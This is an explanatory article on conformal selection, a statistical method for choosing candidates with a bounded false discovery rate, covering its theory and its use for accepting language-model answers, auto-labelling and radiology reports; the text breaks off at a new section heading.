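# Conformal selection in use: language-model outputs, drug discovery and training-data identification

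## What is conformal selection, and what does it guarantee?

Conformal selection is a statistical method for picking items out of a pool before anybody knows which of them are good. A laboratory may have ten thousand untested molecules and the money to test a few dozen. A company may have a batch of machine-written answers and want to release only the correct ones. A prediction model can rank the items, and conformal selection determines how far down the ranking to go. The user sets a tolerable share of wrong picks, say 10%, and the method returns a list whose share of wrong picks is, on average, no higher than that. This works with any prediction model, even a poor one, but the user needs a set of labelled examples that are comparable with the items in the pool.

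The statisticians Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès introduced conformal selection in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022), which combines two older tools. The first, conformal inference, compares a new case with old labelled cases to give any model's output a known error rate. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s and set it out in a 2005 book. The second, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure of 1995, selects results from many statistical tests while limiting the share of errors among those selected. The closest earlier work, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021), combined the same tools to flag outliers. There, the analyst sees each new item in full and tests whether it comes from the same source as a clean reference set. Jin and Candès addressed the case where the property of interest, such as whether a molecule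 works, is unknown until someone pays to measure it.

### What counts as an error

The test pool holds m candidates, and it is not known which of them meet a criterion fixed beforehand. The criterion might be that a molecule's activity exceeds a cutoff c, or that an answer agrees with a reference answer. Candidates that meet the criterion are called targets, and the rest are called nulls. A prediction model scores every candidate, with higher scores for more promising ones.

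Suppose the method selects 20 candidates and 3 of them turn out to be nulls. The false discovery proportion (FDP) of that list is 3/20, or 15%. In general

FDP = (number of selected nulls) / (number of selected candidates),

and an empty list has an FDP of zero by convention. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of the FDP over repeated draws of the data, both the labelled examples and the test pool. Conformal selection guarantees that the FDR is at most q, a level that the user chooses in advance. Many papers write alpha for q.

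Selecting nothing avoids all false selections, so a second measure, power, is necessary. Power is the expected share of all the targets in the pool that make the list. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024), which applies the method to the outputs of language and vision models, explicitly puts the FDR limit first, enforcing it strictly and then seeking as much power as it allows.

Jin and Candès defend the FDR mainly in terms of cost. If each shortlisted candidate leads to an interview or laboratory test that costs roughly the same, the FDR is the expected share of follow-up work that is wasted. They concede that counting all errors equally makes less sense when some cost far more than others.

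### Why prediction sets do not suffice

Conformal inference already had a standard output, the prediction set, which is a set of possible labels that contains a new item's true label with a chosen probability, called the coverage. For a molecule that is either active or inactive, the set may be {active}, {inactive}, both labels (in effect an abstention), or occasionally empty. Running this at 90% coverage and selecting every molecule whose set is {active} does not guarantee that nine in ten of those selected will be active.

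Prediction sets with 90% coverage can still produce a list of picks that is mostly wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 molecules are active. At 90% coverage, about 100 sets can miss the true label, and the misses can fall on any of the molecules. All 100 may be inactive molecules with the set {active}. If the 30 active molecules also have the set {active}, a list of every molecule with that set contains 130 molecules, of which 100, or 77%, are false. If the other 870 sets contain both labels, they cannot be wrong, so coverage is exactly 90%. This example is extreme, but Jin and Candès found that about 80% of such picks were false in a real HIV screening dataset.

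Raising the coverage level to 99% may not solve the problem. Only ten sets may then miss, but more of the active molecules will also get the set {active, inactive}. If only ten of them keep the set {active}, half of the list is still false. The problem is that coverage is an average over all items, while the user cares about a subset chosen for its extreme predictions. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) treats this as a general problem of selective inference, in which a statement that holds on average over all cases may fail once one conditions on the outcome of a selection rule.

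The Bonferroni correction is a crude fix that divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. With q = 0.10 and 1,000 candidates, each set would need 99.99% coverage. Because these methods rank each candidate against labelled examples, reaching that coverage requires at least 9,999 examples. The correction is also much stricter than most users want, since it limits the chance of even one false pick. In Jin and Candès's simulations, it found almost none of the targets.

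### The procedure, step by step

Conformal selection drops the fixed coverage level and lets the cut-off depend on how many candidates look good. It has four steps.

1. Train a score. The user takes one part of the labelled data and fits any model to it. From here on the score stays fixed.
2. Hold out a calibration set. These are n further labelled examples that played no part in training. The model scores them, and it scores the m candidates in the test pool as well.
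3. Compute a conformal p-value for each candidate. This is the candidate's rank among calibration examples, rescaled to lie between zero and one. A small value means that few calibration nulls score as high as this candidate, which is evidence that the candidate is a target.
4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH). Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m. Select the k candidates with the smallest p-values, or nobody if there is no such k.

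To see why the last step uses this rule, suppose for now that the p-values of nulls are spread evenly between zero and one. Then at most about mt of the m candidates should be nulls with a p-value below a cut-off t. BH sets t = qk/m and finds k candidates below it, so at most about qk of those k should be nulls, a share of q. Because t increases with k, a pool with many strong candidates gets a looser cut-off than a pool with few.

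When the same cutoff c applies to every candidate, the procedure selects all candidates whose scores are above a threshold set by the calibration data. The model alone ranks the candidates. Jin and Candès show that in large samples the best score is one that rises with the probability that a candidate is a target, which a good classifier already estimates. A worse score reduces power, but the FDR limit still holds.

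### Two forms of the p-value

Two versions of the p-value are in use, and they differ only in the denominator. Let K be the number of nulls among the n calibration examples. The clipped p-value of a candidate is

p(clipped) = (1 + number of calibration nulls that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

The null-reference p-value is

p(null-reference) = (1 + number of calibration nulls that score at least as high) / (K + 1).

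The extra one in the numerator stands for the candidate itself and keeps the p-value above zero. An identity follows at once:

p(clipped) = (K + 1)/(n + 1) × p(null-reference).

Jin and Candès note this relation in an appendix, and Choi (2026) derives from it, in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, that BH with clipped p-values at level q selects the same candidates as BH with null-reference p-values at level q(n + 1)/(K + 1), capped at one. Choosing between the two forms therefore changes only how strict the test is.

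The clipped form ignores the calibration targets in the numerator but counts them in the denominator because it comes from a more general recipe. Jin and Candès start from a function V(x, y) of a candidate's features x and outcome y that never falls as the outcome rises, such as the outcome minus the model's prediction. For calibration examples, they compute V with the true outcome. A candidate's outcome is unknown, so they use the cutoff c instead. The p-value is one plus the number of calibration values below V(x, c), all divided by n + 1. A high prediction lowers V(x, c), so few calibration values lie below it and the p-value is small.

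The clipped p-value comes from adding a very large constant to V whenever the outcome meets the criterion. Calibration targets then have values too high to fall below any candidate's, so the count includes only nulls, but the ranking still uses the whole calibration set.

The general recipe also covers problems where each candidate has its own cutoff. Jin and Candès give the example of a doctor looking for patients whose cholesterol in a month will exceed today's reading. Using the outcome minus the prediction as the score works here even if the records of former patients lack the earlier reading. The null-reference form needs that reading to identify which former patients were nulls.

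### An example with five candidates

Suppose a calibration set has n = 99 examples, of which K = 60 are nulls, and a test pool has five candidates. The numbers of calibration nulls that score higher than each candidate are 0, 1, 3, 11 and 40. The user sets q = 0.10, so the BH limits for the five ranks are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10.

| Calibration nulls above the candidate | Clipped p-value (divide by 100) | Null-reference p-value (divide by 61) | BH limit |
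|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.066 | 0.06 |
| 11 | 0.12 | 0.197 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 0.672 | 0.10 |

With clipped p-values, the third candidate passes because its p-value, 0.04, is below its threshold of 0.06. The fourth fails, and BH selects three candidates. With null-reference p-values, the third candidate fails because its p-value is 0.066, and BH selects two.

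Both versions use the same scores and the same 60 nulls, but they make different assumptions about the pool. With null-reference p-values, the FDR of BH is at most q times the share of nulls in the test pool. Bates and colleagues prove this bound for outlier testing, and it carries over to this setting. If 60% of candidates are nulls, a nominal level of 10% gives an FDR of at most 6%, which is at least four points below the limit. The clipped form in effect raises the level to close this gap. The calibration set suggests that about 61% of candidates are nulls, so the level becomes 0.10 × 100/61, or 16.4%. Multiplying 16.4% by a null share of 60% gives 9.8%, just under the 10% limit.

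If each example in the calibration set and the pool is a null with probability π, the average of (n + 1)/(K + 1) over the random number K is exactly (1 − (1 − π)^(n+1))/π, which is slightly less than 1/π. Multiplying this by q and the null share π gives a bound on the FDR slightly below q. The clipped form allows the extra pick but relies on the null share in the calibration set, so its FDR can exceed q if nulls are more common in the pool than in the calibration set. The null-reference form does not depend on that share.

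The clipped form gains more when fewer of the calibration examples are nulls. If 97% of them are nulls, as is typical in drug screening, the factor (K + 1)/(n + 1) is close to one and the two lists are nearly the same. Jin and Candès ran simulations with eight ways of generating data and three learning algorithms, using 1,000 calibration examples and q = 0.10. The average FDP over 1,000 runs stayed below 10% in every configuration. The clipped form always had the highest power, and its FDR was often very close to the limit.

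### Why the rank of a null is uniform

The claim that the p-values of nulls spread evenly depends on exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues informally describe a sequence as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Formally, the joint distribution of the items stays the same under every permutation. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite collection are also exchangeable, so exchangeable items need not be independent.

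Consider the 60 calibration nulls of the example together with one new null from the test pool. That makes 61 scores. If the 61 items are exchangeable, the new one is as likely to have the highest score as the second highest, the third highest or the lowest. The number of calibration nulls above it is therefore 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 60, each with probability 1/61, and its null-reference p-value takes each of the values 1/61, 2/61, …, 1 equally often. The probability that a null has a p-value of 5/61 or less is exactly 5/61. (Ties between scores can only make the p-value larger, which is the safe direction.)

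This holds however good or bad the model is. Even a score that is pure noise treats the old nulls and the new null in the same way, so the new one's rank is still uniform. For the same reason, the method needs no large sample and no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. Classical rank tests, which are older than conformal inference, rest on the same property, as *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) explains.

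For the clipped p-value, the probability that a candidate is a null and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t. Among nulls alone, the probability of a p-value that small can exceed t. In the example, a null has a clipped p-value of 0.05 or less whenever at most four calibration nulls outscore it, which has probability 5/61, or 8.2%. Six in ten candidates are nulls, so the probability that a candidate is a null and has such a p-value is 8.2% × 0.6, or 4.9%, which is within the 5% limit.

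Jin and Candès prove the joint statement for their general recipe by comparing the real p-value with an imaginary one, which uses the candidate's true outcome in V instead of the cutoff. With the true outcome, the candidate would be exchangeable with the calibration examples, so its rank among all of them would be uniform. For a null, the true outcome is at or below the cutoff, so the real p-value is at least as large as the imaginary one. A candidate is therefore a null with a small p-value no more often than a uniform p-value would be small. The probability also covers the randomness in whether a candidate is a null, whereas in ordinary hypothesis testing the null hypothesis is a fixed statement about the world.

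The method's main assumption is that calibration examples and test candidates are exchangeable, meaning that swapping a labelled example for a new candidate would not change their joint distribution. A user can ensure this by design, as when a laboratory tests a random sample of molecules from its library and then screens the rest. The assumption is doubtful if a firm calibrates on last year's job applicants and they were more capable than this year's. The null-reference form requires somewhat less, since only the nulls in the calibration and test sets need to be exchangeable.

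The user controls three smaller conditions. The user must train the score without using the calibration set or the test pool, choose a cutoff c that does not depend on the calibration data, and fix q before looking at the results.

### Why a shared calibration set does no harm

BH has a simple proof when the p-values are independent, but here they are not, because every candidate is compared with the same calibration set. If the calibration nulls happen to have unusually low scores, for example, all the candidates look good at once.

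The dependence between any two candidates is weak. Bates and colleagues calculate that in outlier testing, the p-values of two candidates that are not outliers have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration examples. With 99 examples, that is about 1%. The dependence can still add up across a large pool, and they show that it invalidates some well-known methods. Fisher's combination test, for example, pools many p-values to test whether there is any outlier. When run at a nominal error rate of 5% on a pool three times the size of a large calibration set, it raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

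BH keeps its guarantee because the p-values are positively dependent. They have a property called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), which roughly means that if one null's p-value is higher, the other p-values are at least as likely to be high. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that BH's guarantee holds under PRDS, and Bates and colleagues showed that conformal p-values with a shared calibration set have this property.

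Dividing the FDR up among the candidates shows why direction matters. A null on a list of length k adds 1/k to the FDP. If the list's length were fixed at k, the null would be selected with probability at most qk/m, because its p-value is uniform and the BH cut-off is qk/m. Its expected contribution would be at most qk/m × 1/k = q/m, so the contributions of all m candidates would add up to at most q.

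In reality the length of the list varies with the data, but positive dependence makes this harmless. A null tends to have a small p-value when the other p-values are also small. The list is long then, so one more false pick is a smaller share of it. The varying length would be a problem if nulls were selected mainly when the list was short.

Conformal selection complicates the proof because its p-values use the cutoff in place of the true outcome. Jin and Candès handle this one candidate at a time. They take a single selected null and replace its p-value with the one its true outcome would give. This value is no larger, and lowering the p-value of a candidate already on the BH list leaves the list unchanged. The altered set of p-values has the required positive dependence (PRDS), so the bound of q/m holds for that candidate. For data that are exchangeable but not independent, such as draws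 without replacement, they give a separate proof that does not use PRDS.

### What the guarantee leaves open

An FDR of at most 10% limits the average share of errors among the selected candidates, but it does not guarantee that each one has a 90% chance of being a target. For example, a list of ten might contain nine candidates with a 2% chance of being nulls and one with an 80% chance. The expected share of errors is 9.8%, within the limit, even though the tenth candidate is probably a null. A candidate's p-value is a rank, not the probability that the candidate is a null, which also depends on how common targets are in the pool.

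The guarantee limits the average false discovery proportion (FDP), not the FDP of any particular list. For example, nine lists with no errors and a tenth made up entirely of nulls have an average FDP of 10%. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, stress that the realised FDP can be well above its average. They also warn that the guarantee no longer holds if a user sees too few selections at 5% and then moves to 10%. The average is taken over calibration sets as well as test pools, so someone who keeps using an unlucky calibration set for years may repeatedly see too many errors.

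Finally, conformal selection does not guarantee how many targets the list will contain. The list may be empty, and often will be if the score is weak. A small calibration set can also leave it empty, because it limits how small a p-value can get. With n = 99, the smallest clipped p-value is 0.01. In a pool of 1,000 candidates at q = 0.10, BH accepts a p-value of 0.01 only if at least 100 candidates have one that small, so the list is either empty or has at least 100 members. Choi works out the consequences of this minimum for the null-reference form, and the same reasoning applies here. If the pool contains 30 targets, at least 70% of the picks in any non-empty list are false. The average share of false picks can then stay at or below 10% only if at least six runs in seven return an empty list. With 499 calibration examples, the minimum falls to 20 picks, so a list could consist mostly of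 targets.

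## How is it used to decide which language-model answers to accept?

Conformal selection applies to a batch of machine-written answers with little change, with the answers as the candidates and the acceptable ones as the targets. Gui and colleagues developed this use in Conformal Alignment, presented at NeurIPS in 2024. In the paper, "alignment" means only that an output meets a criterion the user has chosen, which can be as simple as sharing enough words with a known answer. AI researchers usually use the word more broadly, to mean that a system behaves as people intend or in keeping with their values.

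### Turning text into a pass or a fail

Conformal selection leaves the language model and its answers unchanged. The user collects prompts with references, such as questions with known answers, and runs the model on them. An alignment function scores each output against its reference, and an output passes if its score is above a cutoff c. New prompts have no references, so the user cannot compute this score for their outputs.

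A second, much smaller model predicts whether a new output would pass. The user trains it on part of the reference data, using only information that will also be available for new prompts, such as how much the language model's answers vary when it answers the same question several times. The rest of the reference data becomes the calibration set. The method then computes clipped p-values from the predicted scores and applies BH.

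Most of the new work is in this set-up. Earlier applications of conformal selection started from a numerical outcome, such as a molecule's activity, but text has no such outcome until someone defines one. The alignment function provides that definition, so it determines what the guarantee is about. In large samples, the number of good answers accepted depends on how often the language model is right and how well the predictor separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

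### Trivia questions and reading comprehension

Gui and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 7,700 questions from CoQA, which refer to a supplied passage. The answers came from OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, older models that Meta released in 2022 and 2023. An answer passed if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer was at least 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Each run used 500 test questions and 100, 500 or 2,000 reference questions, and the results are averages over 500 runs.

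The FDR stayed within the limit at every level from 5% to 95%. Power differed greatly between the two models. On TriviaQA at q = 0.05, it was about 0.50 for LLaMA-2 and close to zero for OPT.

LLaMA-2 was wrong on about a quarter of the questions and OPT on about half. Roughly 375 of LLaMA-2's 500 answers were therefore right. With a power of 0.50, the method accepts about half of these, or 190, along with about ten wrong answers. Accepting all 500 would have included about 125 wrong answers. The method avoids most of these, but it leaves the other half of the right answers for a person to check.

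A simpler rule uses the model's own confidence in its answer. Gui and colleagues showed each model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and accepted the answer if the model gave "true" a probability of at least 1 − q. This rule exceeded the FDR limit on TriviaQA, and on CoQA it did so at every level. It also found fewer of the correct answers than Conformal Alignment, even though it let more errors through. The probabilities were therefore too high and also ranked the answers poorly, and rescaling them would fix only the first problem.

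Each model answered every question 20 times. The first answer was the candidate, and all 20 were used to judge whether it was correct. The best predictors of correctness measured how many words the 20 answers shared. For OPT, the weakest predictors were the model's own rating and the number of distinct meanings among the answers, and results for LLaMA-2 were similar. Logistic regression was enough to combine all the features.

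A few hundred reference questions are enough, according to the paper. With only 100, the p-values cannot get small enough for a strict limit. Only 30% of the reference questions went into the calibration set, because the rest were used to tune the features and train the predictor. With 100 reference questions, the calibration set has 30, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/31. At q = 0.05, BH must then accept at least 323 of the 500 answers or none at all. That minimum falls to 67 answers with 500 reference questions and to 17 with 2,000.

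In one run on answers from LLaMA-2, the method accepted those with a predicted score above 0.388. Asked how many E tiles a Scrabble set has, the model answered 2 instead of 12. That answer scored 0.190, so the method did not accept it. Asked for the club in the film *Cabaret*, the model answered "Kit Kat Klub", which scored 0.505 and was accepted. This answer is correct, but the experiment counts it as a false selection because the reference answer is "KitKat" and the two have no word in common under ROUGE-L.

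### Chest X-ray reports

The second experiment was on a task where errors matter more, writing radiology reports from chest X-rays. Gui and colleagues joined an image encoder to the small language model GPT-2 and trained the combined model on 43,300 examples from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. To judge the generated reports, they used CheXbert, a program that reads a radiology report and fills in 14 labels, most of them for findings such as fluid around the lungs. A generated report passed if at least 12 of its 14 labels matched those of the radiologist's report.

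The FDR again stayed within the limit. Power was lower than for the trivia questions, which the authors attribute to a harder task and a model with limited training. As with the trivia questions, word overlap between repeated reports was the best predictor, and 500 reference reports were enough. In one example, the model described a substantially enlarged heart where the radiologist had found a normal one. That report scored 0.194, below the threshold of 0.592, so the method did not accept it.

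Gui and colleagues' theorem guarantees that, averaged over many batches, at most a share q of the approved reports fail to match the expert's report. A match means that enough of the labels extracted from the two reports by a program, CheXbert, agree. A report that misses a collapsed lung can therefore pass if the other 13 labels agree. This guarantee is weaker than Gui and colleagues' statement that a share 1 − q of the approved reports would match a human expert's reading. They acknowledge that CheXbert and human readers can disagree, and they suggest using human judgements instead. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) had radiologists judge 970 generated reports and found no positive link between a related CheXbert score and clinical acceptability.

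### Accepting machine-made labels

People who build datasets increasingly use models to label them, but the quality of the labels varies. Microsoft reported accuracies between 48% and 94% across tasks for its own labelling service. In *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) propose Conformal Labeling, which keeps only some of the model's labels and limits the expected share of wrong labels among those kept. They call this expected share the false labeling rate, which is the same as the FDR.

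The user draws a random sample from the unlabelled dataset and pays people to label it. This sample is the calibration set and the rest is the test pool. Because the sample is random, the two are exchangeable. Conformal Labeling ranks the model's labels by a measure of uncertainty that the model already supplies, so it needs no labelled data to train a predictor. For multiple-choice questions, this measure is one minus the probability that the model assigns to its chosen option. For longer answers, it is the average uncertainty over the least certain tenth of the text.

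To select answers, Huang and colleagues compute null-reference p-values and run BH at level q(n + 1)/(K + 1) instead of q, where K is the number of wrong labels in the calibration set. They present this correction as an advantage over Conformal Alignment. But Conformal Alignment already runs BH at level q with clipped p-values, which selects the same candidates because of the identity between the two kinds of p-value. The only difference in this step is a random tie-break that makes the p-values slightly smaller.

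The correction makes a large difference compared with uncorrected null-reference p-values, because good models make few errors. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gets 6.6% wrong, or about 20 of the 300 calibration problems. The correction then raises the level from 5% to about 72%, which increases power from 0.1% to 94.8%.

The table gives some of the results as percentages, averaged over 1,000 random splits. MMLU and MedMCQA are multiple-choice tests, with MedMCQA covering medicine, and HumanEval+ is a set of 164 programming problems.

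| Task | Limit q | Model | Wrong, all answers | Wrong, accepted answers | Share accepted | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 10 | Qwen3-32B | 33.4 | 9.9 | 38.3 | 51.7 |
| MMLU | 10 | Qwen3-32B | 21.4 | 10.0 | 72.4 | 82.9 |
| MATH-500 | 5 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 | 4.9 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| MATH-500 | 5 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.2 | 4.8 | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 5 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.3 | 4.8 | 73.9 | 75.5 |
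| HumanEval+ | 5 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 2.3 | 2.4 | 100 | 100 |

The last row is the least informative, though it looks like the best result. Qwen3-4B-Thinking gets 2.3% of the programming problems wrong, which is already below the 5% limit, so the method accepts every answer and the ranking has no effect. The user gains statistical support for skipping the selection.

In the two MATH-500 rows, DeepSeek's model makes slightly fewer errors than Qwen's, but the method accepts only half as many of its answers. Its uncertainty score evidently separates right answers from wrong ones less well. As models improve, a good uncertainty score can therefore matter more than a further gain in accuracy, at least while the error rate is still above the limit.

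Agreement between repeated answers also helps on the hardest problems from the same source. At q = 2.5%, Huang and colleagues replaced the built-in uncertainty measure with the share of sampled answers that agreed with the majority, and power rose from 27% to 95% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Part of the gain comes from better labels, since the majority answer was wrong in 6.2% of cases and the single answer in 8.9%. This approach requires running the model several times on each problem.

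### Methods that promise a bound with high probability

Selective prediction, an older line of work, also lets a model abstain when its confidence is low. Huang and colleagues compare Conformal Labeling with one such method, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), proposed by Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017. SGR tries many confidence thresholds and calculates, for each, an upper bound on the error rate among the answers above it. It keeps the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. The guarantee holds with a stated probability, which was 80% in these experiments, so the chosen threshold has a true error rate within the limit for at least 80% of calibration sets.

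SGR accepts fewer answers than Conformal Labeling. With Qwen3-32B on MMLU, its power was 76%, compared with 83%. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MATH-500, it was 45%, compared with 95%. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking on HumanEval+, SGR accepted 1% of the answers, while Conformal Labeling accepted all of them.

Small calibration sets explain much of this. HumanEval+ leaves only 100 problems for calibration. Showing with 80% confidence that an error rate is below 5% requires 32 problems with no errors, since 0.95 to the power of 32 is about 0.19. SGR needs more because it tests many thresholds at once.

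SGR has lower power, but it also gives a stronger guarantee in one respect, so the comparison is not exact. Its bound holds, with 80% confidence, for the threshold the user actually has, whereas Conformal Labeling limits only an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn.

The two methods also limit different error rates. SGR limits the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of false selections divided by the expected number of selections. Suppose one batch yields 100 accepted answers with 5 wrong, and another yields 2 with 1 wrong. The ordinary FDR averages the two error shares, which gives 27.5%, while the marginal FDR pools the batches, which gives 6 wrong answers out of 102, or 5.9%. The marginal FDR therefore gives little weight to small batches. Gui and colleagues add that no method can control it when every candidate is a null, because it then equals one for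 any method that ever selects anything. The ordinary FDR can stay low in that case if the method selects nothing often enough.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes two later methods for question answering. COIN sets its threshold with upper confidence bounds, as SGR does, so it limits the error rate among accepted answers with high probability. LEC uses an expected error rate instead, which allows a less conservative threshold.

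PAC ("probably approximately correct") labeling, which Candès and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits the error rate over a whole dataset. It sends uncertain items to experts, whose labels it assumes are correct, and keeps the machine's labels for the rest. If experts label half the items, a dataset with 5% errors overall can have 10% errors among the machine's labels. In Huang and colleagues' test on MMLU, PAC labeling with a 5% limit left 6.9% errors among the accepted machine labels. The guarantee allows this, but the error rate is too high for someone who needs the 5% limit to hold for the machine labels alone.

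### A set of answers, or a shorter answer

Two other conformal methods for language models respond to every question, but they return something other than the model's original answer. The method in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) returns a set of answers for each question. It generates answers one at a time, discards those that look poor or too similar to earlier ones, and stops when the confidence score for the whole set is high enough. It uses calibration data to choose the thresholds for these three decisions. For at least a 1 − δ share of possible calibration sets, the set returned for a new question contains at least one acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − ε.

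Such a set suits a user who can recognise the right answer on sight. A radiologist, for example, could choose among several draft reports. Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays with a stricter criterion than Gui and colleagues used, requiring all 14 CheXbert labels to match. A set may be of little help to a user who does not know the answer. Gui and colleagues ran the procedure on TriviaQA with LLaMA-2. For a question about what losing two tennis sets 6–0 is called, a double what, the set contained only the correct answer, "bagel". For a question about the name of the brothel in *The Best Little Whorehouse in Texas*, it contained the correct answer, "chicken ranch", and three variants of "Miss Mona's". More than 40% of the sets had at least four different answers. For nearly 30% of the questions, fewer than a fifth of the answers in the set were acceptable.

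Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, return one answer with the doubtful parts removed. GPT-4 splits its answer into separate claims, and they score each claim by how often it recurs in five further answers to the same prompt. They drop claims that score below a threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a new text. For each calibration example, they find the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are correct and stay correct at every higher threshold. They use a high quantile of these thresholds for new prompts, so that the whole shortened answer is correct with probability at least 1 − α.

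The method was tested on 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and the claims were checked by hand. For short biographies, only about a quarter of GPT-4's original answers were free of errors. Removing around half of the claims raised that share to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, removing a tenth of the steps had a similar effect. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the filtering of claims to models that describe images, including X-rays.

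Gui and colleagues object that shortened answers become vague. A biography without dates may be correct and still fail to answer the question. The guarantee for shortened answers is also an average over all prompts, and an answer with no claims left counts as correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 shortened answers contain an error and 500 are empty. The error rate is 10% overall but 20% among the answers that still contain claims. In Mohri and Hashimoto's biographies, most answers kept about half of their claims, so this was not a serious problem. Conformal Alignment avoids the problem by calculating the error rate over the accepted answers only, but it gives the user no answer to the questions it does not select.

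### What acceptance means for the user

The limit on wrong answers holds on average over many batches with fresh calibration data. Huang and colleagues measured how far single batches stray from it, using Qwen3-32B on MMLU with the limit set at q = 10%. With 1,000 calibration questions, more than 10% of the accepted answers were wrong in 48% of the runs, but the share stayed below 11.5% in nine runs in ten. With only ten calibration questions, nine runs in ten stayed below 21.4%.

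DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gets one of the 164 HumanEval+ problems wrong. Huang and colleagues put 100 problems in the calibration set and 64 in the test pool, and set a limit of 1% on the average share of accepted answers that are wrong. In 39% of the splits, the one error falls in the test pool. The calibration set then has no errors, so the method accepts all 64 answers, and 1.6% of them are wrong. In the other splits the test pool has no errors, which brings the average down to 0.6%. The limit therefore holds on average, but it is exceeded every time the calibration set has no errors.

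The average can also hide high error rates in particular subjects. On MMLU, the error rate among accepted answers was within the 10% limit overall but above it for machine-learning questions. Huang and colleagues ran the method separately on each of the three subjects they examined, which brought all three within the limit. This requires enough calibration questions in every subject, and the user must know beforehand which groups matter.

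Whether an answer is accepted also depends on the rest of the batch, so a user cannot assume that the same decision would hold in another batch. At q = 10%, BH always accepts an answer with a p-value of 0.04 if at least 40% of the batch have p-values of 0.04 or less, but it may not accept that answer in a batch with many harder questions.

A rejected answer is not necessarily wrong, as the LLaMA-2 results show, and it can go to a person or to a stronger model. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to decide which inputs a small model on a device can handle and which should go to a large model in the cloud. The small model returns a set of possible labels, and the set passes if the large model gives those labels enough total probability. Because the large model supplies the references, this check needs no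 human labelling. The guarantee then concerns agreement with the large model, so any mistakes that the two models share go undetected.

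## Does that guarantee hold once a language model is in use?

### A label that stands in for the truth

The guarantee covers only what the label records, such as word overlap with a reference answer, which is a proxy for correctness. Suppose 5% of the accepted answers fail the proxy test and 4% of those that pass are wrong. The wrong answers that pass make up 4% of 95%, or 3.8%, of the accepted answers, so up to 8.8% are wrong in total. The total could be lower because some answers that fail the proxy test are right, as "Kit Kat Klub" was in the trivia test.

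If a share r of the accepted answers that pass the proxy are wrong, the limit on true errors is q + (1 − q)r. Lowering q reduces only the first term, so with r at 4%, a q of 1% still allows almost 5% true errors. Gui and colleagues call the choice of alignment score an open problem.

The user can estimate r by having people check a random sample of the accepted answers. Checking all the model's answers would not work, because the filter changes the mix of answers. The predictor learns which features make an answer pass the proxy, including any that lead the proxy to pass wrong answers.

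### Mistakes in the calibration labels

Human labels also contain mistakes, and their effect depends on the kind of mistake. If labellers mark bad answers as good, too few answers in the calibration set are counted as nulls, the p-values come out too small, and the FDR can exceed its limit. If they mark good answers as bad, some high-scoring answers are wrongly counted as nulls, and the method accepts too few answers.

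In *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, Yu, Wei and Jing (2026) produced both effects in simulations of conformal selection with numerical outcomes. They added random noise to 1,000 calibration outcomes. The FDR rose well above its limit when the noise raised the outcomes on average. Noise that lowered them left the FDR within the limit but sharply reduced power, and even noise that averaged zero reduced power by more than 20%.

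Random mistakes in pass-or-fail labels also tend to make the method too strict. Suppose such mistakes flip 10% of the labels. A group in which 10% of the answers are wrong will then appear to contain 18% errors, because 9% are wrong answers still labelled wrong and 9% are right answers now labelled wrong. Even a group with no errors will appear to contain 10%, so a method that limits the apparent share to 10% can accept only a group with practically no real errors.

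*SCOPE* (2026) tests how wrong calibration labels affect a related method, which decides when to trust a language model's verdict on which of two responses is better. With the error limit set at 10% and up to 20% of the labels flipped, the true error rate stayed below 10%. It fell as more labels were flipped, but at 20% many configurations accepted almost no verdicts.

Yu and colleagues propose a correction that raises the limit on apparent errors from 10% to 18% if the user knows that 10% of the labels have flipped at random. For other patterns of mistakes, it weights each apparent error by the probability of a real error divided by the probability of a recorded error. The user has to know how often one label turns into another or estimate it, for example from a small set with clean labels. The FDR limit then holds only in large samples.

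The practical version of this correction assumes that labelling mistakes depend only on the true label, not on the answer. This is doubtful when a language model does the labelling, because it may accept the same plausible errors that the answering model makes confidently. Those mistakes raise the FDR. Neither set of experiments with random noise tests this case.

### When the prompts or the model change

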